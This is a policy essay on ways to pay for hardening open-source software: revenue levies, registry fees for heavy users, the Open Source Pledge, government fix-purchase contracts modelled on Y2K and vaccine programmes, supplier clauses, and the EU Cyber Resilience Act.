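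Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open source, wants to charge businesses through the software licence. ITPro's *Bruce Perens* reports that he is considering a revenue threshold of about $5 million, above which businesses would pay to keep their changes to the code private. Wol (2024), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, objected to a version that would take 1 percent of a larger business's entire revenue. A supermarket chain with sales of $10 billion and a profit margin of 2 percent would owe $100 million, or half its profit, even though its business is groceries rather than software. A software company with sales of $50 million would owe only $500,000.

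A new licence also covers only the code whose authors adopt it. Companies could keep using existing versions of OpenSSL or Log4j under the old terms, and those versions have the flaws that need fixing now.

None of these three ideas seems to have reached a legislature. Revenue from the House bill would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care. In Europe, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, has called for a levy of 1 to 1.5 percent on AI companies' European revenue. It could raise hundreds of millions of euros a year, according to Liora's *Mistral AI reveals proposed levy funding European cultural creators*, but the money would go to culture. Open-source maintainers would have to compete for the same tax base with artists and the unemployed, who both have more votes.

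### What rate would raise a billion?

The European Commission has written that the EU spends €264 billion a year "mostly on US proprietary IT products and services", as quoted in dri.es' *Europe turns to Open Source for independence*. The rate needed to raise €1 billion (about $1.1 billion) from that is:

€1 billion ÷ €264 billion ≈ 0.38%

The €264 billion figure is shaky. It appears to come from *La Dépendance technologique Aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), a study by the French economics consultancy Asterès. Asterès interviewed the IT chiefs of six large companies and concluded that companies spend about 2.2 percent of their revenue on cloud services and software. It estimated that 83 percent of this spending goes to American firms, and that 80 percent of the value of those purchases is created in the United States. Applying both percentages to total company spending gives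 the €264 billion. The figure covers only companies, so FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) is wrong to call it "public IT spending".

A levy would fall on the whole price of software, wherever the seller is based. Undoing the two reductions gives the total that European companies spend:

€264 billion ÷ (0.83 × 0.80) ≈ €398 billion

A levy on all of that spending would need a rate of 0.25 percent. A company that spends €1 million a year on software would pay €2,500. Six interviews are weak evidence for a continental estimate, but if the true total were half as large, the rate would still be only 0.5 percent.

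Anthropic provides a simpler example. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, it takes in $68 billion a year:

$1 billion ÷ $68 billion ≈ 1.5%

No sensible legislature would charge only one company, and the rate would fall if other AI firms paid too. The calculation mainly shows that the money exists. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the government could tax revenue from the use of AI models at 3 percent and redistribute it. On Anthropic's revenue alone, that would raise about $2 billion a year. However, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. A levy on revenue is due even when a company makes no profit, and a levy of $250 million a quarter would have made that loss 44 percent larger.

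In May 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a tax on cloud-based software. Officials expected it to raise $1.1 billion for state and local governments in the coming budget year and $2 billion a year after that, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Newsom Pitches Software Tax to Raise Billions in New Revenue* (2026). So one state's sales tax on part of the software market could cover the whole cost of hardening if all the revenue were spent on it.

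### How long have other levies taken?

| Levy | Initial rate | Yield | Time to first payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil-spill fund | 5 cents per barrel | Roughly $300 million a year at first | Nine months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill |
| US drug-review fees | $100,000 for a full application | $36 million planned for the first year, now over $1 billion a year | Under a year after the law, about eight years after an earlier proposal |
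| French digital services tax | 3 percent of certain digital revenue | About €280 million for the first year | About eight months after the bill |

Congress created the oil-spill fund in 1986 but didn't authorise a tax to finance it or any spending from it. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of crude oil. The oil industry began paying the tax in January 1990. Even with the fund already in law and the disaster on television, Congress didn't authorise spending until that August, 17 months after the spill.

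The drug fees are a better model of how to win over the payers. Drug makers resisted them in the 1980s, when they suspected that the fees would just replace the regulator's existing budget. They accepted them in 1992 because the money would hire additional reviewers and the regulator promised faster decisions. The law also allows the fees only if the government keeps up its own spending on reviews. A software levy could copy that condition to stop governments from cutting their open-source programmes as soon as the levy came in.

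France was the fastest, introducing a bill to tax digital companies in March 2019 and collecting the first instalment that autumn. The European Commission had proposed an EU-wide tax in 2018, but EU tax laws need the agreement of every member state, and several objected. The French money went into the general budget, so France didn't need to set up an organisation to spend it. If a levy for open source also took eight months from bill to first payment, and its fund then took six months to award contracts, as the Sovereign Tech Fund can, work would start 14 months after the bill was introduced.

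A government could save most of that time by lending the fund money and using the levy to repay the loan. The US oil-spill fund can similarly borrow up to $1 billion from the Treasury. The legislature would still have to approve the loan, but it could do so before settling every detail of the tax. Taxpayers would carry the risk that the levy never passed.

### Charging heavy users of package registries

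Package registries can charge companies without a new law. In September 2025, the organisations behind several registries published a joint letter, *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025). The eight signatories included the Python Software Foundation, the Rust Foundation and Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, the main registry for Java. They complained that a few donors were paying for services that large companies used heavily and often wastefully. Among other remedies, they suggested charging high-volume users for better service while keeping ordinary use free.

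Open VSX, which the Eclipse Foundation runs, was the first to do this on a commercial scale. It distributes extensions for code editors built on the same base as Microsoft's VS Code, including many of the new AI coding tools. When it went down in July 2025, companies that had never contacted the foundation called to say their products had stopped working. In April 2026, seven months after the letter, the Eclipse Foundation (2026) launched a paid service with guaranteed reliability. Amazon, Google and the coding-tool company Cursor were the first customers.

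Two of the foundation's managers explained the charge on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). It is aimed at companies that make more than three requests per second, far more than an individual developer needs. Fewer than about 20 companies account for most of the use. The foundation had asked for donations, but they didn't keep up with the registry's growth. Many large companies find it easier to pay an invoice than to approve a gift, because a manager can explain an invoice as the price of something the business needs, while donations are among the first things cut when budgets shrink.

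Open VSX's revenue isn't public. Its team grew from one person to the equivalent of eight full-time employees in about a year, mostly because of security work. At $290,000 each, they would cost $2.3 million a year, or about $116,000 per company if split equally among 20 heavy users. Amazon could easily afford that, but it would only pay for running the registry.

A charge on downloads might raise more. Registries will serve over 10 trillion package downloads in 2026, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026). At that volume, a charge of one hundredth of a cent per download would raise $1 billion. But many of those downloads are automated systems fetching the same package repeatedly, and companies would keep copies on their own machines if they had to pay for each download. If that cut downloads by 90 percent, the charge would raise $100 million.

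Few companies would need to pay. Sonatype's *Beyond IPs* reports that 1 percent of internet addresses accounted for 83 percent of the data that Maven Central sent out. That makes billing practical, but the revenue would depend on a few customers, each of which could build an alternative.

Maven Central has decided to charge some publishers. Under Sonatype's *Clarifying Maven Central Publisher Tiers and Commercial Use* (2026), organisations need a paid plan from October 1, 2026, if they publish in very high volumes or if their packages support a commercial product. Codename One, which makes tools for building mobile apps, had moved its new releases to its own storage by the end of August because Sonatype's limits didn't suit the way it publishes and it didn't want to pass the cost on to its users.

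Registries also have a strong claim to any money they collect. Michael Winser of Alpha-Omega estimated that a registry the size of Rust's could cost $5 million to $8 million a year to run, not counting much of the bandwidth and infrastructure, according to Slashdot's *'Open Source Registries Don't Have Enough Money To Implement Basic Security'*. Ten such registries would need $50 million to $80 million a year. The joint letter argues that fees would free up donations for maintainers. That is probably right, but the amount would be small at first. Alpha-Omega gave package registries $1.75 million in 2025, and redirecting all of it to upstream fixes would cover less than 0.2 percent of a billion dollars.

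### The Open Source Pledge

Companies that join the Open Source Pledge promise to pay maintainers or foundations at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. The Pledge doesn't handle the money, so each company chooses whom to pay. In effect, members charge themselves a levy at a published rate, and anyone can check roughly whether a company has paid its share. Ronacher points out that outsiders can estimate how many developers a company employs, so counting developers works for the same reason counting windows did.

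Open Source Pledge's *Member Companies* reports payments of $9.2 million since the pledge began in 2024, including $4.6 million in the past year. The 37 members employ about 800 developers and paid an average of $5,700 per developer, nearly three times the pledge's minimum. Sentry, Posit, HeroDevs and CodeRabbit paid two-thirds of the past year's total. The largest member has 160 developers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft aren't members.

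These companies are generous for their size, but to raise $1 billion at the minimum rate, the pledge would have to cover 500,000 developers, more than 600 times as many as it does now. Only part of the money goes to security, because the pledge supports open source generally. After two years, the members are still mostly small companies that sell tools to developers and can improve their reputation among them by joining, a benefit that a bank would not get.

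A government could make the pledge compulsory. The United States has about 1.7 million software developers, so a levy of roughly $600 per developer would raise $1 billion. But this would tax hiring people to write code at a time when AI can write much of it. Revenue is a better base, because under a per-developer levy a company that replaced half its developers with AI would pay half as much while using at least as much open-source code.

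### Objections to a levy

Companies would probably pass the levy on to their customers, as opponents of the OSnews proposal point out in the comments. At 0.25 percent, though, a €100 software subscription would cost 25 cents more, and the fixes protect those customers. A levy on software sales also avoids the problem with Perens' 1 percent, because a supermarket would pay in proportion to the software it buys instead of the groceries it sells.

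Another commenter expects the money to end up in pensions or defence. Governments do divert earmarked taxes, and many finance ministries dislike earmarking on principle. The oil-spill and drug-review laws show that a legislature can reserve money for a purpose, but a later legislature can reverse that decision. That risk matters less for a one-year repair programme than for permanent maintenance.

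Ronacher supports funding open source but doubts an automatic charge would work, because it would make the money easier to collect but much harder to distribute. Popularity is a poor guide to importance. Sentry depends heavily on the rrweb library but keeps its own copy of the code, so rrweb doesn't appear in an automated list of Sentry's dependencies. Some projects also have nobody who could legally receive a payment.

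This objection is strong against a subsidy for every maintainer, but hardening doesn't require giving everyone a fair share. A fund can rank projects by how much damage a flaw would do, then pay engineers to check and fix them. Where a project has no organisation of its own, the fund can hire an outside firm. It would make some mistakes, but the larger problem would be spending the money well quickly enough. Existing organisations could probably use only $100 million to $200 million well in the first year, so if a levy raised $1 billion immediately, most of it would go unspent that year.

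Companies that already contribute will want a discount, and it seems unfair to charge Google the full rate when it has fuzzed other people's code for free since 2016. But if companies could deduct everything they already contribute, a $1 billion levy might raise almost nothing. Boysel and colleagues valued organisations' existing contributions to open source at $7.7 billion a year, mostly in working time. A workable rule would allow deductions only for cash paid to upstream security work and for security fixes that maintainers had accepted, up to perhaps half the bill. Red Hat would then have a good reason to publish how many of Lightwell's patches upstream projects accept.

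Companies based abroad could try to avoid paying. Basing the levy on sales to customers in the country, as value-added tax does, solves much of this problem because it applies wherever the seller is based. Mensch's levy would work similarly. But most of the largest payers in Europe would be American, and Tech Jack Solutions expects such a charge to meet significant resistance in transatlantic trade talks. The US government threatened France with tariffs over its digital tax, and France then postponed some of the payments.

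The first country to adopt a levy also pays for fixes that everyone else gets for free. That gives a small country a good reason to wait, but the reason is weaker for the EU because European companies spend about €398 billion a year on software and cloud services. The levy would pay for itself if it prevented losses to those companies equal to 0.25% of that spending.

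## Could governments buy the work?

Governments could buy open-source fixes in much the way the United States bought vaccines in 2020. An American agency could probably sign its first contracts about two months after getting the money, which would be faster than a levy because a levy needs a new tax first. Governments could also require their software suppliers to maintain the open-source code they sell. That might raise more money over time, but most of it would arrive after the first year.

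### Contracts that agencies could sign within months

In a direct purchase, a legislature sets money aside, or an agency takes it from its existing budget. The agency picks the projects that matter most and signs contracts with security firms or open-source foundations. Their engineers check flaws and write patches, and the maintainers review and release the patches. The agency pays for the results.

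A government contract can take most of a year to sign. Some US agencies can instead use an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from the main rulebook for federal purchases. The two sides negotiate the terms from scratch, which helps organisations that don't normally work for the government, such as most open-source foundations. Congress must authorise each agency to use these agreements. The Defense Department has that authority for research, prototypes and production. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, uses it for research and prototypes.

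The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has measured how long such awards take. The figures below, from GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021), cover the time from the contracting agency's request for bids to the award.

| Awards | Number | Median time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine agreements | 6 | 54 days | 27 days to about 8 months |
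| Earlier Defense Department prototype agreements | 11 | Nearly 10 months | 45 days to about a year |
| Ordinary contracts related to weapons | 129 | About 9 months | Under a month to over 4 years |

So the special agreements were no faster than ordinary contracts before the pandemic. Officials sped up the vaccine awards by adding projects to existing agreements and letting some companies start before the terms were final. An emergency law also let lower-ranking officials approve large awards and tell Congress afterwards. Without that law, a Defense Department prototype agreement above $500 million needed an under secretary's approval and 30 days' notice to Congress. Several smaller contracts, perhaps one per programming language, would need less approval than a single $1 billion contract.

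The routine repair of 10,000 projects is hard to call a prototype. A trial of AI-assisted patching on 200 projects would fit better, because the department's definition includes new uses of commercial technology. If the firms won the trial work in open competition, the department could give them a larger production contract without another competition, but only after they had completed the trial successfully. When the government wanted 200 million more doses from Pfizer, the company hadn't finished delivering the first 100 million, so the department bought the extra doses through ordinary contracts for $4 billion.

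Agencies without this special power can use a letter contract, which lets a firm start work before it and the agency agree on a price. The two sides generally have to settle the terms within 180 days, or before the firm has done 40 percent of the work. Ordinary contracts are for goods and services that the agency itself uses, but federal agencies run so much open-source code that they could probably justify thousands of fixes on those grounds.

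None of these powers comes with funding, so Congress would have to provide it, as it would for the federal share of IFP's Operation Patchlight.

The EU has had an emergency purchasing power since May 29, 2026. A new regulation lets the European Commission buy for member states, or jointly with them, during a crisis in the single market, according to Arthur Cox's *Public Procurement*. It is unclear whether a wave of software flaws would count as such a crisis, though the shutdown of government websites in October would be a good argument that it should. The Digital Commons consortium is already piloting an EU Sovereign Tech Fund, according to *How the EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source to the Test* (Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu, 2026). The easiest step may be to give more money to Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which already buys maintenance by contract, though the fund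 would have to shorten its six-month process.

### The year-2000 repairs

Many older programs stored years as two digits and so couldn't tell 2000 from 1900. Their owners had to find and correct the affected code before the end of 1999.

In October 1998, Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money for software repair, with $2.25 billion for civilian agencies and $1.1 billion for defence. President Clinton signed the law on October 21 and sixteen days later released the first $891 million to 18 agencies, with more than half going to the tax service (White House, 1998). He released another $338 million on December 8 (White House, 1999), bringing the total to more than $1.2 billion within seven weeks of signing the law. By the end of May 1999, agencies had allocations totalling 79 percent of the emergency fund.

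The fund moved quickly because Congress had approved the whole sum in advance. The president could release it in stages, without another vote, as agencies submitted plans. A fund for open-source fixes could work the same way.

But the agencies had a head start that open-source projects lack. They knew which systems they owned, had staff and contractors, and had reported more than $3 billion in year-2000 costs before the emergency money arrived. An agency buying open-source fixes would first have to find engineers, and some projects have nobody who can legally accept a payment.

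The federal government also paid for only a small part of the country's Y2K repairs. Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, estimated total American spending at about $100 billion, with a peak of around $30 billion a year. Federal agencies estimated their own spending at $8.7 billion. Businesses paid for their own repairs because a bank, for example, would suffer if its payroll program failed, and nobody else would fix it. When Log4j has a flaw, the same bank can wait for others to fix it. Relying on owners could still work for installing patches, but not for producing them.

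Officials in the 1990s left responsibility with the owners because firms that expected a rescue might have done less themselves. Similarly, if a government offered to pay for every fix, Google and IBM might quietly reduce their own work on shared code. The government could require large users to match some of its money.

The federal cost estimate also grew, from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999). That growth is a good reason to treat the $1.2 billion estimate for open-source hardening with caution. Agencies postponed other computer projects to free up people and money, while demand for computer security work kept growing. A rush to fix open-source code would similarly take security engineers away from other work.

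Everyone could see the Y2K deadline in 1999, and no attacker was studying the repairs to learn how to break into unrepaired systems. Open-source hardening has no such deadline to force a reluctant legislature to act.

### Buying vaccines before they existed

Vaccines usually take ten years or more to develop, and a company that builds a factory before its trials end may lose the whole investment. In 2020, the US government took on much of that risk through Operation Warp Speed. By March 2021, it had committed $20.5 billion to developing and making COVID-19 vaccines.

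The US government supported some companies while they were still testing their vaccines. Merck's candidate didn't work well enough, and its development ended in January 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021), so the government's support for it produced no usable doses.

The U.S. government agreed to pay Pfizer and its partner BioNTech for COVID-19 vaccine doses only if the vaccine succeeded. Under the deal, which BioNTech (2020) announced on July 22, 2020, Pfizer would deliver 100 million doses after making them and getting approval or emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The price was $1.95 billion, or $19.50 a dose, with an option to buy 500 million more, according to FDAnews' *U.S. to Pay Nearly $2 Billion for Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine*.

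A similar promise could work well for open-source fixes. Security firms could hire engineers knowing that somebody would buy their work, and the government wouldn't pay for scans that produced no fixes. Several firms could work at once, as the drug companies did.

However, Pfizer could afford to wait for its money. A small security firm can't pay ten engineers for six months on a promise of later payment, and a volunteer maintainer certainly can't, so a contract for fixes has to provide some money in advance. Vaccine doses are also identical, and the FDA judged whether the vaccine worked, whereas patches range from one line to a redesign and nobody has the FDA's role. Each library also needs its own fixes, while one successful vaccine can protect millions of people.

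The vaccine programme also had poor records. GAO found that agencies had not properly identified at least $1.6 billion of the $12.5 billion they committed to COVID-19 work through other transaction agreements. The federal database showed $7.2 billion going to one management firm, which had passed nearly all of it to five drug companies. An agency that wants to fix 10,000 projects would probably need an intermediary too, and should publish who finally gets the money.

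### A contract for verified fixes

The contract could start with the cheaper plan of fixing only flaws of high or critical severity. At the rates in the central cost estimate, the 10,000 projects contain about 42,500 such flaws. The government could promise to buy up to that many fixes at $5,000 each, for a maximum of about $213 million.

| Part of the price | Per fix |
|---|---|
| Checking AI findings, about 1.6 for each serious flaw | $950 |
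| Writing and testing the patch, 15 hours | $2,250 |
| Maintainers' review and release, 5 hours | $750 |
| Independent verification, 4 hours | $600 |
| Management and risk | $450 |
| Total | $5,000 |

The firm keeps $3,650 per fix after the maintainers and the verifier get their shares. Ten engineers could deliver about 900 fixes a year, which would bring in $3.3 million and cost about $2.9 million in labour. The government could pay a quarter of a year's expected payments upfront, enough to cover roughly the first three months of wages. The whole contract would need about 470 engineers, not counting verifiers. That is 18 times as many as Alpha-Omega has placed, but far fewer than the 2,100 people needed to check and patch everything.

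A fix should count as delivered when the project has released it and a test that triggered the flaw in the old version no longer triggers it in the new one. Writing a patch isn't enough, because Anthropic's and Athena's results show that many findings and patches can pile up before a release. The government could hold back a fifth of the firm's payment for 90 days, in case the patch breaks something or the same mistake turns up elsewhere in the code.

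If a project has no active maintainer, the firm could earn half its usual share by getting the main distributors, such as Debian and Red Hat, to adopt the patch. In Europe, the proposed Open Source Maintenance Instrument might eventually take over some of these projects, since the European Commission wants it to be able to fork them.

A separate security firm should verify the fixes and charge by the hour, so that it earns no more by approving them. It would rerun the test for each fix, read the patch and rate the flaw's severity. The repair firm shouldn't rate severity, and neither should its AI model, because models tend to rate flaws too high. Verifying 42,500 fixes at four hours each would take about 90 people working full-time for a year. Once a repair firm had a good record, the verifier could read a random quarter of its patches and only rerun the tests on the rest.

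Maintainers should get paid for their review time whether or not they accept a patch. If they earned money only by accepting it, they would have a reason to let bad code through.

A flat price invites firms to look for easy money, so the contract needs a few restrictions:

- The government pays only for serious flaws, and only once per underlying mistake, even if the repair takes ten patches.
- The flaw must have been in a version released before the government announced the contract. Otherwise, someone could add flaws and get paid to remove them.
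- Each firm takes on whole projects and has to deal with every serious flaw it finds there, so it can't pick out the one-line repairs.

The third rule could ruin a small firm that had to fix a flaw like PHP's memory-cap flaw, which took several people ten weeks. For such cases, the verifier could approve an hourly rate up to an agreed limit.

The agency also shouldn't hold a list of unpatched flaws, because that would raise the same worries about theft and spying as Gold Eagle does. The verifier could keep the details and give the agency only a running count until each fix is public. Gold Eagle could pass on the flaws it collects, but its launch announcement didn't cover what commitments software developers would make to write patches, according to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

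Paying per fix doesn't fund work that prevents flaws, such as better fuzzing or rewriting code in Rust. A government should buy that work separately, by the hour or by agreed stages, as the Sovereign Tech Fund does. Prizes are better for inventing tools, and DARPA has already paid for some good tools this way.

This contract would do well on all four tests except size. It would use only about a fifth of $1 billion, though the government could extend it to less serious flaws if firms found enough engineers. The money would be new if the legislature added it to existing security budgets, and the government would pay mainly for released upstream fixes.

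### Making suppliers maintain what they sell

A government could require in its software contracts that each supplier list the open-source components in its product. Every year, the supplier would have to get security fixes worth a set amount accepted by those projects, or pay the same amount to their maintainers or to a common fund. Suppliers would add the cost to their prices, so taxpayers would pay much of it. But companies competing for a contract would have a reason to do the work cheaply.

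The US government had a rule that could have been a starting point. A 2022 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) required agencies to get signed statements from software producers about how securely they developed their products. The standard government-wide process dates to 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

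President Trump's administration then undid it in two steps. In 2025, the administration withdrew a Biden directive that would have made collecting these statements part of the federal purchasing rules (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). On January 23, 2026, Vought, the budget office's director, cancelled the 2022 memorandum and its companion. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he called the requirements "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software. They may use the old form and may require suppliers to provide a list of a product's components on request.

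Open-source projects lost little money from this, because the old rule didn't require suppliers to pay maintainers. But they lost a standard process that a later government could have extended to upstream work. Each agency now sets its own security conditions, though, so a large buyer such as the Defense Department could probably add a clause on upstream work without waiting for the rest of the government.

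The EU is moving towards buying more open-source software, but its June 2026 package would do little to make suppliers maintain it. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act includes an open-source-first principle for public purchases of cloud and AI software, and would have public bodies make software bought with public money available for reuse. FSFE, which campaigns for free software, warns that it may contain loopholes. The wider strategy isn't binding. As dri.es points out, "open source first" is only a preference, and a buyer in a hurry can find reasons not to follow it.

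The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had asked the Commission to reward bidders for contributing code or money to the open-source components they use. OSI found that the proposed act would make participation in open source a factor in judging bids, but had no explicit criterion for contributions to those components and no incentive for companies to support the ones they depend on. The Commission also promised guidelines on writing tenders, but not a ban on tenders that demand a particular proprietary product. If governments use more open-source software and nobody pays more for its upkeep, the same maintainers will have more users relying on them.

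A stronger rule could go into the EU Public Procurement Act, which the Commission proposed on September 9, 2026. According to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, the act would replace three directives with one regulation that applies directly in every member state. But McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* estimates that such a law can take up to two years to pass, so this one might not pass until late 2028.

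Public buyers may not have to wait that long. The European Commission recently awarded a cloud contract with independence from foreign control as the main criterion, and devised its own way to measure it, according to *Commission boosts open and interoperable digital ecosystems for public administrations* (2026). It could try the same with upstream maintenance in its next large software tender.

The clause could be fairly cheap. EU public authorities spend over €2.6 trillion a year on purchases of all kinds, according to EU Reporter's *Commission seeks views on the revision of the public procurement directives* (2025). A billion dollars is about €909 million:

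€909 million ÷ €2.6 trillion ≈ 0.035%

That is 35 cents for every €1,000 of public purchases. There doesn't seem to be an official figure for software alone. If software and cloud services make up 2 percent of the total, which is a guess, governments spend €52 billion a year on them:

€909 million ÷ €52 billion ≈ 1.75%

A company that sold €10 million of software a year to European governments would owe €175,000, or about two-thirds of the cost of one security engineer. If software were only 1 percent of purchases, the rate would have to be 3.5 percent.

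The money would come in slowly, because a new clause usually applies only when a contract is signed or renewed. If contracts last four years and come up for renewal evenly, a quarter of them would have the clause by the end of the first year, and the average over that year would be an eighth. A clause designed to raise $1 billion a year would therefore raise about $125 million in its first year. Governments could speed this up by starting with cloud subscriptions that renew every year.

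Suppliers would also try to meet the requirement with work they were already doing, such as improvements to their own open-source products. The clause should therefore count only payments to projects the supplier doesn't control, and security fixes those projects have accepted. A small supplier could pay into the common fund and avoid most of the paperwork Vought complained about.

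## Could liability law make software sellers pay?

Liability law can make software sellers pay for the harm their products cause, even if they don't sell to governments and so aren't bound by clauses in public contracts. New EU laws will probably push sellers to spend much more on security. But most of the duties begin in December 2027, and a seller can meet them without paying any upstream project.

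### How much would a liable seller spend?

Suppose a company sells a door lock that opens with a phone. A flaw in its software has a one-in-50 chance of letting in burglars, who would take $10 million from the company's customers. The expected loss is $200,000. If the customers bear it, the company has little reason beyond its reputation to fix the flaw. If the company has to compensate them, it will spend up to $200,000 on a fix. A $300,000 fix would cost more than the expected loss, so the company won't pay for it, and shouldn't.

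But sellers rarely pay for all the harm. Some customers never learn how the burglar got in, and others decide suing isn't worth the trouble. If the victims recover only a quarter of their losses, the company will spend at most $50,000. A company with only $1 million can't pay $10 million, so its expected loss is only $20,000.

Sellers' incentives also depend on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, a seller pays for the harm its defective product does, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it reasonably should have. Negligence rules encourage sellers to do what a court would expect, such as installing updates for known flaws, but give them much less reason to search other people's code for unknown ones.

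Liability works even worse when one upstream flaw harms the customers of many sellers. Suppose 200 sellers use the same library, and a flaw in it creates an expected loss of $50,000 for each seller's customers. An upstream fix would cost $100,000, because it has to work for everyone. A seller could instead spend $20,000 on a private patch that switches off the faulty part in its own product.

| What liable sellers do | Cost to each seller | Total cost |
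|---|---|---|
| Leave the flaw and pay for the harm | $50,000 expected | $10 million |
| Each make a private patch | $20,000 | $4 million |
| One pays for the upstream fix | $100,000 for one, nothing for the rest | $100,000 |
| All share the upstream fix | $500 | $100,000 |

A seller that can't count on the others will make the private patch. Together, the 200 sellers then spend 40 times what the upstream fix would have cost, and everyone else who uses the library still has the flaw.

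Liability makes cooperation easier because it shifts the losses from thousands of customers who can't repair the code to 200 companies that can. Any six of those companies would save money by splitting the cost of an upstream fix instead of each patching separately. A trade association could arrange that if its members knew they all had the same flaw.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. National authorities enforce it with fines, so it isn't mainly a way for victims to get compensation. It doesn't cover medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own rules. It also doesn't cover websites that aren't part of a product, which probably include most of those that European governments switched off in October 2026.

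Manufacturers, including software companies, must exercise "due diligence" over the components they use, even free ones from volunteers. How much they must check depends on the risk. They might look at whether a component gets regular security updates, search public databases for known flaws in it, or run extra tests. The first two are cheap. If a product has 300 dependencies and an engineer at $150 an hour spends 15 minutes on each, those two checks cost $11,250. They would catch abandoned libraries but not undiscovered flaws, and PHP would have passed them in September 2026.

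A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the maintainer and deal with it in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share the code with the maintainer. This is the act's best measure against private patches, since it turns Red Hat's voluntary promise to submit fixes upstream into a legal duty for every manufacturer. But a patch that switches off a feature is no use to people who need that feature. Maintainers also have to review whatever they receive, and the manufacturer doesn't have to pay them for the work.

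The duty could add to the flood of reports. If 40 manufacturers each use AI to find and report the same flaw in a library, its maintainers might spend 20 hours reading the reports, at half an hour each. Shared fixes may need just as much care, because OpenSSF (2026) warns that AI-written patches often treat a symptom and leave the cause in place.

A manufacturer could avoid having to report flaws by never looking for them. To prevent this, the act requires "effective and regular tests and reviews" of each product, but the authorities will have to decide what counts as effective.

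Manufacturers must also provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time. Five years is a minimum, as the Italian technology company noze points out in *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and longer-lived products need longer support. A heating controller might last ten years and contain a library whose maintainers support each version for two. Its manufacturer would have to keep moving to newer versions, write its own backports, or buy them from a service like Lightwell. All three options cost money, but none of it has to go to the maintainers.

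The act could at least help a funder decide where to spend. Each manufacturer must keep a machine-readable list of its product's components, covering at least the direct dependencies. National authorities may collect these lists and combine them, without naming companies, to see which open-source components Europe relies on most. A library that is only an indirect dependency could be missed.

### Fines and dates

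A company that breaks the act's main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €250 million. If that company sees a 1 percent chance of the maximum fine, avoiding it is worth €2.5 million. The company will probably spend much of that on what inspectors are likely to ask for, such as risk assessments, component lists and test records. The act doesn't reserve any of the fines for open-source projects.

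So far, only the duty to report attacks applies. It began on September 11, 2026. The component checks, upstream reports, shared fixes and support periods all begin on December 11, 2027. No amendment in 2026 seems to have moved these dates, and *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, still listed them in mid-October.

Products already on the market when the main rules begin are covered only if the manufacturer later makes a substantial modification. An ordinary security fix doesn't count as one, which is sensible because manufacturers would otherwise have a reason not to fix old products. The European Commission issued non-binding guidance on this and other points in July 2026. *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* (2026) is a favorable response from the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, which welcomed the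 guidance for reducing the risk that routine fixes would bring disproportionate paperwork. But the exemption for existing products also covers many that contain today's flaws.

### The first months of reporting

A manufacturer that learns of an attack using a flaw in its product now has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA.

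Manufacturers had little chance to practise using the reporting platform before their reporting duties began on September 11 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). The platform still wasn't available on September 3, according to Brombach's *CRA Reporting* (2026), and it opened on the day the duties began (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026).

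The platform works only in English, and companies can't connect their own systems to it, so somebody has to type in each notice. In October it also miscalculated the 72-hour deadline by setting it 48 hours after the early warning, so a company that sent its warning after two hours would see a deadline 22 hours too early. These are minor faults in a new system. ENISA's October update didn't give the number of reports, so it is hard to tell how well manufacturers are complying or how many of the attacks used open-source code. ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028.

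Open-source foundations don't have to report until December 2027, so the PHP Foundation had no duty to report the attacks when attackers began trying to exploit the PHP flaws in October. The platform wasn't yet accepting voluntary reports in the middle of that month, so the foundation would have had to contact a national security team directly if it wanted to report them. Reporting may get fixes installed sooner, but it doesn't pay anyone to write them.

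### What maintainers feared

After the Commission proposed the act in September 2022, several open-source organisations warned of a "chilling effect" on open-source development, according to the Wikipedia article *Cyber Resilience Act*. If a company built a volunteer's small library into a million heating controllers, the volunteer might face the same duties and fines as the company, so many people would sensibly choose not to publish.

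The legislators responded by limiting the act to software supplied commercially. A project doesn't become commercial just because a manufacturer donates to it or the manufacturer's employees contribute code. A nonprofit's development work isn't commercial either, if all the nonprofit's earnings after costs go to nonprofit aims. The act doesn't apply at all to people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for.

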